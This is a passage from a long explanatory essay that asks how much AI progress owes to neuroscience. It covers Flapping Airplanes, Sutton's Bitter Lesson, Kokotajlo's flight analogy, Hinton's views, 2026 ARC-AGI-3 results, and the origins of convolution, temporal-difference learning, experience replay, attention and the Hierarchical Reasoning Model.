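Flapping Airplanes, a research laboratory in San Francisco, depends on the data gap but commits itself to very little neuroscience. It launched in January 2026 with $180 million from investors. The brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it with Aidan Smith, who previously worked at the brain-implant company Neuralink. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn, one of the investors, explains the name as a nod to a more biological idea of machine intelligence.

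The founders treat the brain mainly as evidence that other learning algorithms exist, and their company does not plan to copy one from it. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight*, an account by another investor, infers from how little data people need that there may be entirely new ways of learning to discover. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the team is considering new loss functions and might even replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains nearly all neural networks. Cahn expects the company to pursue several approaches. The company estimates that people are between 100,000 and a million times more data-efficient than current models, a range that includes the 270,000 calculated above.

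This position avoids several of the objections to brain-inspired AI. The founders don't need to work out how the brain learns, and they can ignore any feature that evolved for reasons that don't apply to machines. But they also have no guidance from the brain. In the model of search at the start of this section, they know that at least one solution exists but have not narrowed the candidates. The question of inheritance also remains open, because there may be no single algorithm to find if a child learns quickly mostly because of what evolution provided.

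*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised another $1 billion in October 2026 at four times its January valuation, though it had no product on sale. A valuation reflects investors' hopes and is poor evidence about how brains or machines learn. Competitors have also raised or sought large sums for related ideas. They include Core Automation, whose founder left OpenAI to build models that need 100 times less data (The Decoder), and Flourish, which wants to use ideas from the brain to save energy (Stanciuc, 2026).

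In October, the founders of Flapping Airplanes described work that had little to do with biology. They were writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Asher Spector said that a 10 per cent gain in performance per chip would be extremely valuable. A model that matched an ordinary LLM after training on a thousandth of the text would be much better evidence for the founders' original idea, even if its method resembled nothing in the brain.

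## The argument for engineering without the brain

Many engineers think that computation has driven most of the progress in AI and that theories of how people or brains think have contributed little that lasted, so they would expect even Flapping Airplanes to end up working on its chips. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known statement of this view.

### The Bitter Lesson

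In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers usually plan a project as if the amount available to them were fixed. On that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first and pleases the researcher, but it often makes the program too complicated to take advantage of the much greater computation that becomes available later.

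Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of moves. Researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess were dismayed, and objected that people don't play that way. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants whose statistical methods used less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and later got much better results from networks that learn from images.

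Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had shifted to designing networks' architectures and assembling their training data. Convolutional networks, for example, recognise an object anywhere in a picture because their designers built in that ability, and a network that had to learn it would need far more computation. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. His point about architecture is correct, but it is compatible with a milder version of Sutton's claim, that people should build in as little as possible and expect to build in less over time.

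The essay is also more compatible with neuroscience than its admirers often suppose. Sutton warns against "building in how we think we think", and his examples are mostly of expert knowledge about chess, Go or speech. None of the losing programs copied a circuit or a learning rule from the brain. Convolution, which he lists among the few ideas that vision researchers kept, comes partly from recordings of the visual cortex. He recommends search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a neuroscientist studying how the brain learns could agree. Marblestone's proposal to borrow the brain's many loss functions is harder to reconcile with the essay, because evolution built in each inborn drive.

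Sutton does not regard LLMs as the answer, even though they improve with computation and contain few hand-written rules, as the bitter lesson recommends. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world by which to judge whether an action was right. They also depend on a large amount of human writing, which is another way of putting human knowledge into a machine. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He added that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He agrees with Moravec and with Zador and colleagues on this, but he would have a machine learn a squirrel's abilities rather than copy its brain.

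### Would a simple design leave the brain looking any different?

Sutton's cases come from AI's past, while Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers what the brain's complexity implies about the work still to do. Kokotajlo writes about transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI need not be AGI, but he applies the same argument to both.

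Kokotajlo thinks that brains would look just as they do now even if AGI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. He is answering people who think that AGI is far off because the brain has some feature that machines lack and that took evolution a very long time to produce. Evolution could not easily have made brains ten times bigger, because a brain that size would use too much energy, slow the animal down and not fit through the birth canal. It also could not easily have provided ten times the experience, because an animal with a very long childhood is likely to be eaten before it grows up. Refining the brain was easier, since evolution was already testing variations on millions of animals. Some of the brain's inborn machinery may even have nothing to do with ability, and may instead keep a clever animal interested in reproducing.

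Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes the point exact. Let "easy" mean that a simple design would be enough and "hard" that none would:

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{complex brain})}{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{complex brain})} = \frac{P(\text{complex brain}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{complex brain}\mid\text{hard})} \times \frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}$$

Suppose that evolution had a 95 per cent chance of producing a complex brain if AGI is easy and a 99 per cent chance if it is hard. Someone who started with even odds and then learned that the brain is complex should lower the odds that AGI is easy only to 0.96 to 1. The brain's complexity is therefore very weak evidence that AGI is hard, and no evidence that it is easy.

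Kokotajlo also says his opponents could repair their argument by showing that AGI requires the feature in question and that engineers won't work out how to supply it soon after they have enough computation. He thinks data efficiency could support a decent argument of this kind. If an AI learned to run a company as slowly as current systems learn, the world might change before it became competent, and it would make expensive mistakes along the way. He is not persuaded, because he suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency.

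### From engines to computation

Kokotajlo guessed that the lack of engines with enough power for their weight had held up the invention of flight. Data his research assistant then collected showed that people first flew at about the time engines matched bird muscles in power for their weight. He concluded that insight and experiment had determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. His guess is more credible because he made it before seeing the data, though he calls the case weak evidence about AI.

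Other machines fit his account less well, because how much power an aeroplane needs depends on how well its designers understand flight. Langley's 1903 engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed about 207 pounds, giving it nearly four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights' engine, which produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. Maxim had enough power to leave the ground a decade before the Wrights did, but could not control his machine. In 1979 a cyclist, Bryan Allen, pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel, although by Kokotajlo's estimate human muscle at its best has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle.

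Kokotajlo would accept some of this, since he claims that more power makes a working design easier to find, not that a bigger engine makes a bad design work. To illustrate this, he imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a low centre of gravity to steady it, and engines 100 times as powerful for their weight. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity would not steady it, so the craft would still have had Maxim's problem despite its power.

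The step from engines to computation has difficulties of its own. The Wrights could calculate how much power they needed before they had an engine, because they had measured lift and drag. Nobody can calculate how much computation general intelligence needs. Kokotajlo's substitute is the amount that a human brain uses in a lifetime, and estimates of that vary enormously. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that about $10^{15}$ operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain, within a range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. Over 30 years, his central figure comes to

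$$10^{15} \text{ per second} \times 9.5 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. By the central figure, AI developers had therefore already passed the milestone. But the range for a lifetime runs from $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$, and developers passed the two ends of that range about eight years apart. By another of Kokotajlo's measures, the number of connections, models may still fall well short of a brain. Kokotajlo attributes the forecast of success within a few years of the milestone to Shorty, a character he invented for his essay, and claims to have only weak evidence for Shorty's position. He also deliberately left the definitions of size and training time open, so it is hard to say when the forecast would have failed.

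Flight may also be an unusually favourable case. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved once. Nuclear fusion would support the opposite conclusion. The Sun shows that fusion can produce power, and physicists long ago identified temperature and pressure as key quantities. They have since heated gas to several times the temperature of the Sun's centre, but there is still no fusion power station. Kokotajlo himself wanted to see a study of many inventions that have a natural counterpart, because one example can't show what is typical.

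### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks when few people believed in them, had long assumed that making them more like brains would make them better. In early 2023 he came to think that digital systems might already learn better than brains in some respects. He left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

One of his reasons was how much LLMs know. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest models at around one trillion. GPT-4 still knew far more facts than any person, so he suspected that backpropagation was better than the brain's method at packing knowledge into connections. His other main reason was that digital models can share what they learn. A company can run thousands of identical copies, train each on different data and combine the changes to their weights, so every copy learns from all the data.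 People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which carry far less information. What a brain learns is also tied to its particular cells and is lost when they die.

The comparison of connections doesn't show that backpropagation is better in general, because a method that stores a great deal in few connections may not be good at learning from little experience. Hinton has pointed out that brains and LLMs face opposite problems. A person has $10^{14}$ connections and lives for about $2 \times 10^9$ seconds, or 50,000 connections for every second of life. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 150 tokens for every weight.

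The argument from sharing is stronger, and it doesn't depend on which method learns faster from the same data. But it supports digital hardware rather than counting against brain-inspired design, since a network that learned exactly as the cortex does would gain the same advantage on ordinary computers. It does count against chips whose behaviour depends on their individual quirks. Hinton had worked on such chips because they would need much less energy.

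Hinton has kept to this view, repeating the argument in lectures at Oxford in February 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks. In August 2025 he said that AGI was probably between five and 20 years away; he had once expected it to take 30 to 50 years.

### Results in the second half of 2026

The most relevant new evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

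ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for OpenAI's model from September 2026. The same model was tested with two different harnesses, the software surrounding the model. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other uses features that OpenAI provides for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long.

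| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features matter. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates the average human tester would score 48 per cent on those games.

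Astra's higher score, 99.9 per cent, is the better guide to what a developer can achieve with the model, while its lower score, 62.7 per cent, is better for comparing companies. The gap between them does not show progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a huge improvement in about two months.

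By November several companies had nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, so these later figures should be compared with the 99.9 rather than the 62.7. Other recent models did badly. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on the first ARC test, which has no interactive games, but only 5.81 per cent on the third.

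The hardest mathematics benchmark is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch AI had substituted for the original in June. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the corrections could account for only a small part of the difference. OpenAI paid for the creation of the benchmark and has access to many of the problems.

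Evidence about long software tasks is less up to date. The research group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its tasks too short to measure anything above that reliably, so the test can't show how much models from the second half of the year have improved. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher in November than GPT-6 Astra had, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

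These companies don't publish their designs in full, but they haven't publicly attributed the gains to a new finding about brains. OpenAI preserved its model's reasoning between moves because it trains and sells its models that way, though the practice might remind a psychologist of human memory. The results are good evidence that engineers could get this far without further help from neuroscience, but not that they could have started without any.

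### What the critics got wrong

Several well-known critics doubt that LLMs lead to AGI, but they don't all want to copy the brain. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported LeCun's opinion that LLMs are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn, largely from video, to predict how the world will change, and that use those predictions to plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He has complained for years that networks are unreliable, especially when a problem is unlike their training data. He also disputed the claim that Astra is AGI.

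Some of the older criticisms have not survived. In January 2022 LeCun said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text. Ordinary chatbots could answer the question within about a year. He also argued that errors must build up as an LLM writes. If each token has a chance $e$ of going wrong, and no error can be put right, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

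$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

If a model made one error in every 1,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now regularly write far more than 10,000 tokens on a single task and succeed, because they check their work and correct mistakes. The formula's arithmetic is right, but it wrongly assumes that errors are permanent.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are the strongest evidence against the claim that these systems can't cope with anything new. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning a game in few moves. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This doesn't close the gap in data described earlier, because Astra was trained on an enormous amount of data, but it shows that a system that needed so much training data can then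 learn a new game from little experience. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9 per cent, and estimates that the energy a brain uses in a 90-minute session of these games would cost less than a cent.

### Reliability and learning after training

Marcus's complaint about reliability is stronger. Astra still invents answers. TNW reports that its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test was 51 per cent, down from its predecessor's 92 per cent. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this rate is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. On some other tests, including one of banking support, Astra did worse than the model it replaced.

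IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives a more direct measure of consistency. On a test of financial and other analysis that uses real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the chance $p$ of success on one attempt would follow from

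$$p^5 = 0.625, \qquad p \approx 0.91$$

Questions differ in difficulty, so the true average for one attempt lies between 62.5 and 91 per cent. Even the higher figure would worry an employer if nobody checked the work. TecStudio also relays reports from another website that users found the same model going round in circles on long tasks and stopping to ask odd questions. Such complaints are weak evidence of how often a problem occurs, but they came in the same week as the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

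Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the differences between AI and living things go deeper. In his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, a response to Sutton's interview, he observed that a newborn zebra can run within minutes, an ability that must come from evolution because the zebra has had no time to learn it by trial and error. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use training on human text as a rough replacement. He calls the results "ghosts" because they are distilled from human writing and never had an animal's body or drives. He thought ghosts might become more like animals in time, or might stay as different from them as planes are from birds and still change the world. The same month he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because LLMs could not keep learning as people do.

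That last objection still holds after the 2026 results. Astra's weights did not change when it learned a game. What it learned was stored in its notes and saved reasoning, so a new copy would have to learn the game from scratch unless someone gave it those records. Changing the weights after training is possible but risky, because fitting them to new examples can damage what the network already knew. A company that serves one set of weights to millions of people also has good reason not to let each conversation change them.

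Engineers can reply, in Kokotajlo's terms, that nobody has shown this kind of learning to be necessary. A model that has a large enough file of notes and is retrained every few months might do without it. This is plausible for facts, which are easy to write down, but less so for the skills that people pick up over years in a job and often can't describe. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle whether such learning is necessary, because its games are short and have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize cites those limits as reasons for not calling Astra an AGI, and is considering tests of open-ended invention next.

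## What AI has taken from neuroscience

The latest models improved through engineering, but they build on older designs, some parts of which may have come from neuroscience. A finding about brains drove an advance if it came before the design, the inventors knew about it, and they would have built something different without it. Dates and publications usually show whether the first two conditions hold. The best evidence for the third is whether other people reached the same design without the finding, whether the design contradicts the biology at important points, and what happens when somebody removes the borrowed part.

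### Convolutional networks

From 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple cells" in the visual cortex of cats, which each responded to light in one small part of the scene. They later described "complex cells", which responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a somewhat larger area, and suggested that each one combined signals from several simple cells. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, used this arrangement in his 1980 neural network, the neocognitron. Layers that detected features alternated with layers that tolerated small shifts in position, and he called their units S-cells and C-cells. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes.

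In a convolutional layer, each unit looks at a small patch of the image, and every unit in a group applies the same weights to its own patch:

$$y_{i,j} = f\Big(\sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}\,x_{i+a,\,j+b} + c\Big)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the brightness of the image at position $(i,j)$, and the weights $w_{a,b}$ are the same at every position, so a group that has learned to detect a vertical stroke in one corner can detect it anywhere. Sharing weights also leaves much less to learn. LeCun's 1989 network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate numbers to adjust, which helped a lot because there were only about 7,300 training images.

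Fukushima knew Hubel and Wiesel's earlier findings well, but in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman finds that shared weights contradict their 1959 paper. Shared weights make the cells in a layer shifted copies of one another. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded responded to areas that differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Some areas had a long narrow centre with broad flanks, and others had flanks of unequal size. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that these areas get larger away from the centre of gaze. The designers of convolutional networks ignored this variation, along with the cells' sensitivity to movement and their preference for one eye or the other, and this made their networks easier to train.

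Engineers also had a reason to share weights that did not come from neuroscience. In the late 1980s Alex Waibel and colleagues used shared weights in a network for recognising speech, because a consonant is the same consonant whenever it occurs in a recording. Somebody would probably have tried the same thing on images even without the research on vision. The alternation of detecting and pooling layers more clearly came from neuroscience, since Fukushima took it directly from the proposed wiring of simple and complex cells. It seems that neuroscience shaped the first convolutional networks, while weight sharing, which greatly reduced the number of parameters they had to learn, was an engineering simplification. Later engineers also found that they could do without convolution given enough data. In 2020 Google researchers cut images into patches and processed them with a transformer, which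 matched or beat the best convolutional networks after training on about 300 million images.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) also attributes the depth of neural networks to the visual cortex's hierarchy of areas. It attributes their normalisation steps, which keep a unit's activity in proportion to that of other units, to a similar process in the cortex. Each of these claims needs checking, as the history of normalisation shows. AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning famous in 2012, had a normalisation step that its designers compared to inhibition between neighbouring neurons. They reported that it reduced error rates by one or two percentage points. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford found that it used more memory and computing time without improving their deeper networks. Engineers developed its replacement, batch normalisation,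 to speed up training.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Many accounts of AI's debt to the brain include temporal-difference learning, a method for learning from rewards that arrive late. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each situation $s$. After every step it compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its new estimate:

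$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then raises or lowers the old estimate by a fraction of the error, $\delta_t$. The number $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A chess program that learns this way can lower its estimate of a position as soon as the next position looks worse than predicted, without waiting for the game to end.

The formula closely describes the behavior of certain brain cells. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from cells in monkeys' brains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Suppose a light comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and take $\gamma$ as 1. Before the monkey has learned anything, its estimates are all 0, so the juice produces an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, and the cells fire when the juice arrives. After training, the unexpected light raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs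 at the light. The juice now produces an error of $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If the experimenter withholds it, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. Schultz's cells likewise came to fire at the light instead of the expected juice, and they went briefly silent when the juice didn't come.

Neuroscientists discovered the match between dopamine and temporal-difference learning too late for it to have inspired the method. Sutton published the theory of temporal-difference learning in 1988, and he, Andrew Barto and others had used versions of the method earlier in the decade. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Schultz described the match with dopamine in 1997.

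Psychology has a better claim than neuroscience to have inspired temporal-difference learning, because Sutton and Barto wanted to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Gershman tests that claim by comparing two of their publications on the subject, from 1981 and 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. He reasons that if the data had been enough to suggest the method, Sutton and Barto should have found it by 1981. They spent the intervening years working out what problem a learner has to solve, and their better account of animal learning came after that.

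This clever comparison sets a high standard for what counts as inspiration. A puzzle can lead someone to an answer years later, and the animal experiments may have kept Sutton and Barto working on prediction. But engineers could evidently also approach temporal-difference learning through games. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM came close to it with a draughts program that adjusted its estimate of a position's value towards the estimate it reached by looking several moves ahead.

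Ideas in this area have since moved from AI to neuroscience. In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved a game-playing system by training it to predict the whole range of possible rewards rather than only their average. They then looked for the same thing in the brain. In 2020 they and neuroscientists at Harvard reported that some dopamine cells in mice respond as though the predicted reward were large and others as though it were small, so together the cells could represent such a range.

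### Experience replay

A program that learns a video game as it plays processes thousands of nearly identical frames in a row, and what it learns from them can overwrite what it learned earlier. With experience replay, the program stores its experiences and trains on a random sample of them. DeepMind's DQN, which learned dozens of Atari games from the picture on the screen, depended on replay. When DeepMind removed replay to measure its contribution, DQN's score at Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

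Hassabis and colleagues said in 2017 that theories of the brain's memory systems had directly inspired experience replay. According to one such theory, which James McClelland and colleagues published in 1995, the hippocampus records events quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new events. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had found physiological evidence of replay in 1994. Cells in the hippocampus that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept.

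But Long-Ji Lin, then a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already introduced experience replay in 1992 to get more out of experience that takes time and resources to collect. DeepMind cited Lin for the idea in its first paper on DQN, in 2013. In its 2015 *Nature* paper, DeepMind called experience replay "biologically inspired" and added citations to work on the hippocampus, though the technique was essentially the same. Hassabis wrote his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus, so theories of memory may well have encouraged DeepMind to try Lin's method and to expect it to work. If so, neuroscience influenced DeepMind's decision to use an existing method.

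### Attention

Psychologists had studied attention for about a century before anyone put it into a neural network. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, who invented the form that led to transformers, drew on his own experience of translating rather than on psychologists' findings or any discovery about the brain. He devised the mechanism in 2014 for machine translation. In an email that Andrej Karpathy later made public, he explained that he had thought of translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the original and his own version. He had a different name for the mechanism, and Bengio suggested "attention" when they were finishing the paper.

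The transformer moved further away from biology. Earlier translation networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sentence one word at a time and carried their internal state forward, somewhat as a listener does. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the recurrence and kept the attention mechanism, so that the network could process all the words of a training sentence at once. This suited chips that do many calculations in parallel, and they trained their best translation model in three and a half days on eight processors. They did not base the change on any finding about brains, and the brain's own connections contain many loops.

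Neuroscientists have since found uses for the transformer. In 2021 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a transformer with a modified way of representing position develops units that resemble the brain cells that track an animal's location. They also showed that this transformer is mathematically close to existing models of the hippocampus.

### How strong a claim the history supports

None of the inventors in the four cases took a finding about brains and built it in unchanged, though Fukushima came closest. Gershman therefore concludes that AI researchers were "loosely inspired by the brain", and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. He points out that neuroscientists also took many of their best theoretical ideas from other fields. For example, information theory came from the study of communication, and neuroscientists used it to explain how the senses encode signals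 efficiently.

The opposing claim became stronger between drafts. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the paper on the embodied Turing test, called neuroscience "an important driver" of progress in AI. The final version, which Gershman quotes, calls it "an essential driver". "Important" requires only that neuroscience helped, while "essential" implies that AI could not have got here without it. Convolutional networks are evidence that neuroscience helped, but none of the four cases comes close to showing that it was essential.

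Gershman's choice of examples favors his conclusion, however. He mentions the artificial neuron among the standard examples but sets it aside, because he wants to examine contributions beyond "general ideas about neural computation". The neuron is by far the largest contribution. McCulloch was a neurophysiologist, and almost every leading AI system still consists of descendants of the units that he and Pitts described. Somebody might have reached similar networks by stacking statistical regressions, but nobody did so first. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* adds synaptic plasticity, the idea that experience changes the strength of connections between neurons. AI took this general idea from neuroscience too, although backpropagation sets the strengths by a procedure that nobody has shown the brain to use.

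AI took these ideas from neuroscience long ago. Speakers at a workshop of the United States National Academies gave examples of machine learning inspired by the brain's architecture, ranging from the perceptron, a simple network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s, to convolutional networks. It is much harder to name a neuroscience finding from the past 20 years that changed the design of a leading AI system.

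### Counting citations

In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, examined the citations linking AI and neuroscience papers. He found that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, such as methods for analysing recordings, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He judges that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

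The tools fit the findings of *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025), which mapped topics and citations on the neuroscience side. It found that AI and neuroscience are still growing together there, with particular growth since the 1990s in work on diseases such as Alzheimer's. A program that finds early signs of dementia in a scan is a useful product of AI, but it doesn't give AI researchers a new idea about intelligence.

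One of two commentaries on Duarte's analysis in The Transmitter points to the rising absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience as a sign of substantial influence. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the number of such papers or their share of the field. If a hypothetical field grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, and its papers inspired by neuroscience grew from 500 to 2,000, their number would have quadrupled while their share fell from 5 per cent to 2. The share would matter more to a historian asking what drove AI, while a neuroscientist looking for colleagues would care about the number. The same commentary notes that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain, but parallels alone don't show that AI borrowed from neuroscience, as the case of dopamine and temporal-difference learning demonstrates.

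The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and proposes tracing the many people who carried ideas between the fields. Hinton and Sutton both took first degrees in psychology, and Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist. Their training could have shaped which problems they chose, and which methods they kept pursuing when others gave up, without showing up in any paper's references. Such influence is plausible but hard to measure, because each of them also learned a great deal of mathematics and computer science.

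Citation counts can understate or overstate neuroscience's influence on AI. Researchers stop citing an idea once everybody knows it, so hardly anyone who builds a neural network today cites McCulloch and Pitts. Researchers also cite work that didn't influence them, and the two DQN papers show that a reference to the brain can appear after the method already exists. Companies publish few details of their leading models, so the counts miss the most important designs. Citations also can't show what the inventors would have done without the cited paper.

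### How the fields parted

David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist and one of Zador's co-authors, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, describes two fields that had common roots but diverged. According to the article, AI is expected to help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still yield discoveries useful to AI in the long term. Duarte dates the split to when engineering intelligent machines became a separate discipline with its own aims and achievements.

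Sussillo's research shows how tools also pass from AI to neuroscience. In 2018 he, Chethan Pandarinath and others adapted a type of neural network from machine learning to analyze recordings of brain activity. A recording of a single movement is usually too noisy to interpret, so neuroscientists had averaged over many repetitions. The network learned regularities across all the repetitions and used them to estimate the underlying activity in each one, which allowed more accurate predictions of arm movements. This was possible because engineers had spent years improving such networks for other purposes.

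### A brain-inspired design put to the test

Researchers can test how much neuroscience contributes to a new AI design by removing the brain-inspired parts and running it again, which they can't do with the history of the field. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which it presented as inspired by how the brain processes information in a hierarchy and at several speeds. Its main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

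HRM has two modules that repeatedly update their internal states. A fast one, with state $z_L$, works on details. A slow one, with state $z_H$, is meant to plan:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \quad \text{at every step}$$

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \quad \text{once every } T \text{ steps}$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, and the model produces its answer from $z_H$. An outer loop then repeats the process from where it ended, letting the model refine its answer up to 16 times. HRM had only 27 million weights, far fewer than an LLM, and its developers trained it on about a thousand puzzles without any text. They reported a score of 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

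ARC Prize checked the result in August 2025 and measured 32 per cent on puzzles that it keeps hidden. It agreed that this was impressive for so small a model. It then looked for the cause by changing one part at a time:

- **Hierarchy.** ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings.
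- **Refinement.** Going from no refinement to a single round added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight roughly doubled the score.
- **Training puzzles.** HRM trains on the worked examples of the same puzzles that it will later have to solve. When ARC Prize left out all other puzzles, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent on the public set, so most of the skill came from practice on those particular puzzles.
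- **Altered copies.** The developers made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating it, swapping its colours and so on. About 300 did equally well.

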